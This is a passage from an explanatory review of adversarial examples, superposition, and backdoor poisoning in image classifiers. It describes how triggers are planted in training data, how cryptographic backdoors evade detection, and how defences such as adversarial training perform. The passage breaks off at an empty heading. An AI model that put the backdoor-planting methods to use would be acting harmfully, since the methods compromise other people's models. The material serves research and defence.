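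They also argued that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% figures. Nakkiran's replication casts some doubt on this. With ordinary PGD at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so it relied more on the visible objects. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. There is good evidence that non-robust features exist, but whether a network relies more on them or on robust features seems to depend on the attack.

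Another respondent, Eric Wallace, found that networks can learn to classify clean images from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, including a model's own training errors. Engstrom and colleagues saw this as the same process, in which a network trained on the wrong labels learns the features that the first model used.

More recent work tries to distinguish the two kinds of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reserves the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough for learning good general representations of images.

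### Superposition

The features account concerns what networks learn from the data, while superposition concerns how they store it. Here, a feature is a direction in a layer's activity, and a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features, A, B and C. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the network spaces the three features 120° apart. If each direction is an arrow of length 1, the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network reads the strength of A by projecting the layer's activity onto A's arrow. If the features have strengths a, b and c, this gives:

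readout of A = a − 0.5b − 0.5c

When only A is present, the readout is exactly right. Packing features together works well when most inputs contain only a few of them, because they rarely interfere.

An attacker can make the features interfere. Suppose the network detects A whenever the readout is above 0.5, and an input has a = 0.65 and b = c = 0. An attacker who can change each strength by 0.1 lowers a to 0.55 and raises b and c to 0.1. The readout is now 0.55 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the network misses A even though its true strength is still above 0.5. With three units and three directions at right angles, the readout would be 0.55 and the attack would fail. In a large layer, many unrelated features can each add a little interference, much as many pixels each add a little in the linear explanation.

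Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks become vulnerable when they represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network represents. They trained 30 networks at different levels of rarity and attacked each one. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference between features. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

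Nobody can directly measure superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few learned features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders made smaller errors on networks adversarially trained with larger budgets. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the activity of robust networks varies in fewer directions, which would also make it easier to rebuild.

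Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. In ResNet18's last stage, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples. In earlier layers, PGD raised the count by only about 10% to 40%. A plotting error in the first version of the paper exaggerated these differences, and they corrected it in September 2025. The PGD result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the extra features caused the mistakes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes.

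### Predicting attacks from interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026; first posted October 2025) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore check whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct label. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

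If wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses for the correct class and the target class, the best attack changes evidence for class i in proportion to:

wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

Perturbations found by PGD matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

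The study also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had strong correlations between classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The results are weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final step of a vision transformer and compared each attack's predicted effect on the other classes with its actual effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of unperturbed images correctly. Without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to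 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more than ten dimensions in their last layer and are still easy to fool, so crowding among the ten classes can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but these experiments did not establish that. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

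### Do the two accounts compete?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the non-robust feature and superposition explanations. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of small network that Gorton and Lewis used, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested. At the two highest levels, the network trained normally kept all 100.

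The set-up made this outcome likely. The attack budget was roughly 1 (10% of the average input size), while a weak feature's value never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could easily overwhelm any weak feature. The network also had to reconstruct its inputs rather than predict a label, so "non-robust" here means little more than "weak". Elimadi chose levels of rarity at which adversarial training consistently drops more features than ordinary training. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a real image classifier.

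The two accounts are mostly compatible, because a network can learn fragile patterns from the data and also store them so that they interfere with each other. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction.

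The mislabelling experiment is hard to explain by interference alone. If a perturbation only activated unrelated features that happened to interfere with "cat", a new network trained on it would learn those unrelated features and do badly on real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering combinations contain parts that are useful for real images, which makes their explanation similar to the features account. Interference specific to one network better explains Nakkiran's examples, which fooled their target but from which other networks learned nothing.

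### Do robust networks see as people do?

If adversarial training removes patterns that people can't see, we might expect robust networks to rely on what people do see. Early evidence supported this. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues observed in 2018 that saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, look like noise for ordinary networks but tend to follow recognisable shapes for adversarially trained ones. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two Gaussian classes, where robust training can align the gradient more closely with the line between the classes' centres.

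Later studies examined more than the maps' appearance. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite experiments in which images designed to control an adversarially trained network also changed people's judgements and the activity of primates' visual cortex. But they point out that two systems can share some sensitivities and still place category boundaries differently.

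Their own study tested those boundaries. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers confidently choose different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, about the same as guessing. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

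The average of about 50% is largely uninformative, because whenever two classifiers disagree over two labels, exactly one of them matches a given person's choice. But all four classifiers scored about the same, which the design did not force. In a simulation where one classifier did share people's categories, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither robust accuracy nor network size reliably predicted which classifiers agreed with participants most.

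Reznik and colleagues did not test any ordinary networks, so their results don't contradict the earlier evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. In a 2020 experiment on smaller images, which they cite, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The generated pictures also lie outside the ε-balls around real photographs, and adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance on where to place the boundaries between categories there.

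## Why does robustness to small perturbations not cover backdoors?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a model trained to ignore small changes to its input would also ignore a trigger. Adversarial training covers only changes within its perturbation budget, and most patch triggers are far larger. The poisoned examples are also in the training set, so training can make the model's response to the trigger robust as well.

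### How large is a trigger?

A patch that covers less than 1% of an image can still far exceed the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, because neither norm measures size by area. A 3 × 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers nine pixels with three colour values each, or 27 of the image's 3,072 values. Each of these can change by up to 1, from black to white. The patch's ℓ∞ size can therefore reach 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 0.031. Its ℓ2 size can reach √27, or about 5.2, which is about ten times the common budget of 0.5.

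Enlarging the perturbation budget ε to cover the patch doesn't work. A patch with both black and white squares on a plain background always changes some pixel value by at least 0.5, because no shade is closer than that to both black and white. The budget would therefore have to be at least 0.5, and as on MNIST, no classifier can be robust at ε = 0.5.

A faint trigger spread over the whole image can fit within the perturbation budget. On a 0-to-1 scale, a blended trigger changes each pixel value by at most its mixing weight α. With α = 0.03, it fits within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), but with α = 0.1, the change can be about three times the budget.

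### Poisoned examples in the min-max objective

Suppose a share p of the training set carries a trigger and the attacker's target label k. The objective from Mądry and colleagues then becomes:

min over θ of (1 − p) · E_clean[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + p · E_poisoned[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x̃ + δ, k) ]

The developer doesn't know which images belong to which term and minimises the total. In the second term, PGD raises the loss measured against k. If the poisoned image is a stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", PGD might fade the square or strengthen the features of a stop sign. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model still outputs "speed limit".

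With dirty labels, the two loss terms may conflict. The first requires the model to predict "stop" throughout the ε-ball around the clean sign, and the second requires it to predict "speed limit" throughout the ε-ball around the triggered copy. These balls overlap only if the trigger's ℓ∞ size is at most 2ε, which is 16/255 at the usual budget of ε = 8/255. If the trigger is larger, the model can satisfy both terms by learning a backdoor that still works under perturbations of size up to ε.

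*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* shows that a model with perfect robust accuracy exists when the ε-balls around examples with different labels don't overlap. The argument also holds for labels that an attacker has chosen, so a model can have perfect robust accuracy on a poisoned training set and still contain a backdoor.

If the trigger is no larger than ε, however, the inner attack can add it to any clean image. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and 5% of the examples are poisoned. A model that ignores the trigger gets the poisoned 5% wrong. If the model responds to the trigger, the attack can make it misclassify every clean image outside the target class, which is 90% of the other 95%, or about 86% of the training set. Ignoring the trigger therefore gives a much lower training error under attack.

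Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that if the trigger belongs to the set of changes used in adversarial training, and there is enough data, the developer either gets a model that resists the backdoor or sees a high robust loss that exposes the poisoning. The proof assumes that the developer can minimise the robust loss exactly, which nobody can do for a deep network.

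They tested the idea on MNIST with an X-shaped trigger and a PGD budget, both limited to 0.3. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked every time at poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. With adversarial training, it worked at most 6% of the time for any target digit. For the digit 0, the error rate on attacked training images rose from 9% without poisoning to 13% at a 5% poisoning rate and 27% at 20%. A model that ignores the trigger should have almost exactly these error rates, since every poisoned example counts as an error.

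With clean labels, the two terms do not conflict at any trigger size, because both favor the correct label. If the trigger is within ε, the balls around clean stop signs include stop signs with the trigger, and training on them works against the backdoor. If the trigger is larger than ε, the objective does not constrain the model's output on a stop sign with a yellow square. The robust loss can then be low whether or not the model has learned the backdoor, so the developer cannot use it to detect the backdoor.

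Manoj and Blum also studied why a model can learn a backdoor on top of its normal task. They defined memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a model can give arbitrary labels without changing its answers on normal data. In their framework, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this capacity, counted over triggered inputs, is above zero. For example, if the data vary in only 10 of 100 dimensions, a linear classifier can have any weights on the other 90 without affecting clean accuracy. A trigger in one of those dimensions can then control the label. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoning rate can be tiny.

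### How much of the trigger can the inner attack cancel?

The inner attack can weaken a trigger even when it can't remove it. Suppose part of the model is a linear trigger detector, which adds up the pixel values where the trigger should be. A trigger that raises each of n values by a adds na to the detector's score. If the attack can lower each value by ε, it can remove nε, which is a fraction ε/a of the signal regardless of n.

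| Change per value, a | Share cancelled at ε = 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 31% | 63% |
| 0.03 | 52% | 100% | 100% |

At the usual perturbation budget, the score for a full-strength 27-value patch falls only from 27 to about 26. Many natural patterns are much fainter. In the artificial example from Tsipras and colleagues, changing each feature by 0.06 was enough to reverse all the weak features. Adversarial training could therefore make a strong trigger relatively more useful to the model, because it reduces the model's use of faint patterns that compete with the trigger.

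This calculation is an illustration and can't predict the budget at which a backdoor stops working, because deep networks aren't linear detectors and training also determines how much weight the trigger gets. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a clean-label patch trigger almost stopped working at 16/255, where the table gives a loss of only 6% of the signal. A stronger trigger also isn't always better for the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses poisoned linear models with many inputs and finds effects of trigger strength that aren't predicted by classical theory, which assumes far more examples than inputs. The same effects appeared in a ResNet-18.

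In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) analysed kernel regression, a nonlinear method that predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training examples and can model very wide networks. When a triggered input closely resembles the poisoned examples, the poison can have nearly its full effect even though small changes to the input hardly change the prediction, so the model's gradient there gives little sign of the poison. Granziol also proved that penalising large input gradients, which ℓ2 adversarial training does approximately, weakens poisoning but reduces the model's ability to fit the data.

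### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

So far, the developer has been honest and only the data has been poisoned, but a dishonest developer can do more. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns the classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a bank customer could get a loan approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount.

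Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for a tester who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for one who can read all the weights.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a black-box construction that works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public one. The company that trains the classifier adds a signature checker to it, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the output. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models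 differ. This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who reads the weights might still notice the checker.

The white-box construction applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. An honest company would draw the first layer's weights at random and train only the output layer. The malicious company does the same with the client's data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that much of post-quantum cryptography assumes to be hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern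 that involves only a few of many variables.

### What undetectability implies for robustness tests

Even if a training algorithm always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples, a company that can plant an undetectable backdoor can make a second classifier in which every input has one. No efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart, so AutoAttack would give both practically the same score. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

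Valid proofs of robustness remain valid despite this result. A sound method such as interval bound propagation never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the budget, so it can't certify the backdoored classifier on such an input. If it certified the honest classifier there, it would distinguish the two. Therefore, if an undetectable backdoor exists for some training algorithm, no efficient sound method with the same access to the model can certify the honest classifier either.

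The constructions are also narrower than this thought experiment. The signature backdoor works with any training algorithm but is undetectable only to testers who can only query the model. The white-box backdoors work only in networks with one hidden layer, which may already have plenty of ordinary adversarial examples. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the cosine network can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

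### Extensions to deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor in deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect. It lets the attacker find two distant inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Finding such pairs without the backdoor key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

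Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box undetectability to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. They add a faint pattern to the weights of the fully connected layers and hide it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise in its weights, so it does not apply if the tester knows the original weights.

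An attacker who can only poison labels has no such advantage. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The defender still has to obtain those examples, which may be difficult if the trigger is rare. The proof does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves using a secret key.

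### Trade-offs between backdoors and defences

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of attack. An attacker making an adversarial example looks for a similar input that a fixed model gets wrong, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor looks for a similar model that gets a fixed input wrong.

"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" studies a game in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function to give the wrong answer on it while leaving almost all other outputs unchanged. The defender then sees a function and one input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if the attacker changes a small enough share of inputs. The threshold depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available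 functions can label in every possible way. With limited computing power, efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which is broad enough to include neural networks.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) considers backdoors that a model's owner plants as a watermark to prove ownership. It proves that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a watermark that others can't remove, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every model trained with similar resources. The proof treats the owner and someone trying to remove the watermark as opponents in a game. If the remover can usually win, the remover's strategy also provides a defence against adversarial inputs. As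 a rule of thumb, a defender needs about T² computing steps against an attacker with T.

The choice between backdoors and robustness is not strict, because for some simple tasks a watermark and a defence can both exist, depending on each side's computing power. Głuch and colleagues also set no limit on how much an input can change and let the defender reject suspicious inputs, so their theorem doesn't show that PGD training makes backdoors stronger.

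### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's outputs over random noise around each input, much as randomized smoothing does. This stops any trigger much smaller than the noise from changing the answer, whatever the company did to the model. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

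*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of averaging nearby answers. A dishonest trainer can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the average is consistently wrong there, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. Adversarial training on dirty labels can do the same around triggered images.

Their alternative is to query the model at random points far from the chosen input and work out the answer from the results. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but has a backdoor for 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60, which gives 87 and 85. A third query adds those to get 72, the correct answer, without asking for 27 + 45. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, each such calculation fails at most 45% of the time, since it uses three queries.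 Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The researchers compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. They proved that similar methods work when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The methods need no access to the weights and make no assumptions about how the attacker built the backdoor. But the true labels must have a known mathematical structure, and nobody has found a comparable rule for inferring one photograph's label from the labels of random others.

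## Does adversarial training make backdoors easier or harder to plant?

Experiments have found both effects, depending on the trigger, the labels and the perturbation budget. PGD training usually weakens faint triggers that cover the whole image. But at commonly used budgets, it can make a small, high-contrast patch far more effective if the attacker leaves the labels correct. Weng, Lee and Wu documented this effect in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). Two years later, Gao and colleagues replied that other budgets and other kinds of adversarial training give the opposite result.

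### A clean-label patch

Weng and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same poisoned data, with and without PGD training. They deliberately used a weak attack, putting a small patch in the bottom-right corner of images from the target class and leaving the labels alone. They left out the label-consistent attack's adversarial perturbation because it might have interfered with adversarial training.

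The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 5%. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
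| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The pattern also held for weaker versions of the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. With the original patch and a poisoning rate of 1%, success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with ℓ2 budgets and with networks twice as wide. Training on FGSM examples had a smaller effect, raising success on ImageNet to only 18.8%.

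A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper pointed out that poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning half of the target class, which few attackers could do. The reviewer also asked what 5% means on ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images. The results at lower poisoning rates partly answer the first concern.

Certified training didn't help either. Weng and colleagues trained networks with interval bound propagation, which doesn't prove robustness to changes as large as the patch. On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it rose from 81.8% to 100%, although the certified network classified only 50.8% of clean images correctly.

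Adversarial robustness and vulnerability to backdoors do not always rise together. Weng and colleagues also tested denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, these layers raised the backdoor's success rate to 99.6% without making the network robust at all. On MNIST, a network with denoising layers and PGD training had 90.6% robust accuracy, but the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time, little more than with ordinary training. Something besides robust accuracy must affect how easily a network learns the patch.

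### Triggers as robust features

Weng and colleagues explained their results in terms of robust features. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on patterns that survive small perturbations, and the patch is one such pattern. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed that without assumptions about the training data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

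This would also explain why the effect is so strong with clean labels, where the patch competes with the target class's ordinary features and adversarial training removes the fragile ones. With dirty labels, the patch is the only consistent clue to the wrong label. Networks trained normally already learn it almost every time, so adversarial training can raise the attack's success rate only slightly.

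As evidence, Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps for an ImageNet photograph with and without the trigger. The adversarially trained network's maps followed recognisable shapes more closely than the ordinary network's did. A NeurIPS reviewer called this explanation too weak because it rested on a single image. Another reviewer accepted that the effect was real but wanted more work on its cause.

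The explanation is harder to accept as stated because of one of the paper's triggers, which sets the blue values in a small region to zero and leaves red and green unchanged. Weng and colleagues describe this trigger as non-robust from a human perspective, so a network that relies on what people see should ignore it. Yet PGD training raised the trigger's success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

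The conflict largely disappears under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, in which a robust feature only has to survive the perturbation budget. Changing a blue value from 120 to 0 takes 120 steps, and the budget allows only 8. The blue-channel result therefore counts against the idea that robust networks learn only what people would notice, but it is compatible with robust features in this sense.

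### Effects on other backdoor defences

Weng and colleagues next asked whether adversarial training interferes with defences that filter the training data. They tested two defences that examine the activity each training image produces inside a network. Spectral signatures removes the images whose activity is furthest from the average for their class. Activation clustering splits a class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. The researchers helped activation clustering by always removing the group with more poisoned images.

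They measured the share of removed images that were actually poisoned:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Labels and training | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Dirty, ordinary | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Clean, PGD | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering | Dirty, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering | Clean, PGD | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |

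With clean labels, poisoned images make up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class at the three poisoning rates. If images were removed from that class at random, the same percentages of them would be poisoned, so both filters did no better than guessing. After activation clustering, the clean-label backdoor still worked 97.5% of the time, while the dirty-label backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0.7%.

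This comparison can't show that adversarial training caused the difference, because it changes the labels and the training method together. Correctly labelled poisoned images stand out less than mislabelled ones, so a filter might miss them after ordinary training too. To separate the two causes, the researchers would also have needed to test mislabelled poisoned images with PGD training and correctly labelled ones with ordinary training.

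The same problem affects their more hopeful result, on repairing a network after training. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network and fine-tunes the network to ignore it. It normally struggles with complex triggers. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary network with dirty labels, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the PGD-trained network with clean labels. The two networks differed in both training and labels. Adversarial training may make triggers easier to reconstruct, but clean-label backdoors may also be easier to remove.

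### Larger budgets

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation budgets, using a 3 by 3 checkerboard patch, clean labels and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. As the ℓ∞ budget grew to 12/255, the backdoor's success rate rose to 100%, in line with the earlier findings. At 16/255, the success rate fell close to zero. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 80% at 12/255 to about 70% at 16/255, so few developers would want to use the larger budget as a defence.

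Gao and colleagues called the earlier findings "incomplete" because they didn't account for the budget. This criticism isn't quite fair, because Weng and colleagues had also trained a CIFAR-10 network at 16/255 in their supplement. The backdoor worked 100% of the time, and the network's clean accuracy was 62.8%. The two groups' results most likely differ because Weng and colleagues poisoned 50% of the target class, while Gao and colleagues poisoned 5%. The network designs also differed. A large budget may therefore defeat a patch only if the poisoned images are rare.

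### Spatial adversarial training

Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels rather than changing their values, is a much better defence against patches. The inner attack searches for the warp, made up of a small displacement for each pixel, that raises the loss most. A budget limits the size of the warp. The model then trains on the warped image with its given label.

Gao and colleagues found that spatial training with a budget of 0.025 reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.03%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. They think the warping works because it distorts the pattern in the patch. An ℓ∞ attack with a small budget can only slightly change the shade of the black and white squares, but a warp can bend their edges.

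Spatial training did little against whole-image triggers, but ℓ∞ training worked well against them. In one such attack, the attacker blended a faint Hello Kitty picture into each poisoned image and changed the labels. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked 98.47% of the time. With ℓ∞ training at just 4/255, it worked 4.56% of the time, and clean accuracy was 87.17%.

With a mixing weight of 0.1, the picture could change a pixel value by up to about six times the training budget, though it changes many pixels much less. Gao and colleagues tried stronger blends in the journal version of the study (2023). Training with a budget of 8/255 almost eliminated the backdoor for weights up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2.

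In the journal version, small budgets for spatial training were enough to stop the patch when the attack used clean labels. With dirty labels, a budget of 0.075 worked in most cases, but not when 10% of the data was poisoned. Gao and colleagues argue that real attackers can rarely poison that much data. That is reasonable for images collected from many websites, but not when a company hands its whole dataset to an outside trainer, as in the BadNets scenario.

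### Is the adversarial part necessary?

Adversarial training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues checked whether random changes to the training images would do as well. They compared methods at similar clean accuracy:

| Trigger | Changes during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | Random warps | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Patch | Adversarial warps | 84.21% | 3.03% |
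| Blended | None | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Gaussian noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Adversarial ℓ∞ changes, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

Random changes weakened both backdoors, and stronger changes weakened them further. Gaussian noise at twice the strength reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 12.53%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.38%. Adversarial changes gave much more protection for the same loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues later compared spatial training with mixup and CutMix, two common ways of combining training images. Mixup and CutMix weakened clean-label patches but did poorly against dirty-label ones.

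A small random component is still useful. When the journal version replaced 10% of each adversarial perturbation with a random one, clean accuracy rose by about one or two percentage points and the backdoors stayed weak. When it replaced 40%, the defence stopped working in most cases.

### Composite adversarial training

Developers don't know which trigger an attacker has chosen, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods that had worked. Their composite adversarial training warps each image adversarially and then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation, with small budgets of 0.025 for the warp and 2/255 for the perturbation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, including dirty-label patches, at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%.

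The average success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. ℓ∞ training alone did not work against the patch, and spatial training alone reduced the blended trigger's success rate only to about 80%. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a finished network using clean data, came closest, averaging 7.77%. Anti-backdoor learning, which tries to identify poisoned images early in training, then unlearn them, averaged 61.16%.

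The main disadvantage of composite training is the loss of accuracy. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, compared with 88.20% under neural attention distillation. On CIFAR-100, composite training reduced clean accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%. Backdoors there succeeded 5.46% of the time on average, but a blended random pattern still worked 22.88% of the time. A developer with some trustworthy clean images might reasonably prefer neural attention distillation because it loses less accuracy.

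Gao and colleagues used larger budgets in the journal version and found two further limits. A trigger made of faint sinusoidal stripes kept a success rate above 10%. Patches also retained some effect when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set.

### The adaptive attack

Gao and colleagues also tried to design a backdoor for networks that are trained adversarially. The attacker adds small perturbations to training images of the target class, chosen so that a network trained adversarially on them will later misclassify images containing the trigger. The poisoned images themselves don't contain the trigger. To find the perturbations, the attacker repeatedly trains a substitute network adversarially and adjusts the poisoned images.

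The attack succeeded 48.68% of the time against ordinary training with perturbations of up to 16/255, but never more than 2.79% against ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255.

This is weak evidence that adversarial training can withstand a determined attacker. The attack worked less than half the time even without a defence, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. They also tested the attack against ℓ∞ training, which a plain clean-label patch can defeat. Testing it against composite training would have been more informative.

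### Dirty labels with both kinds of training

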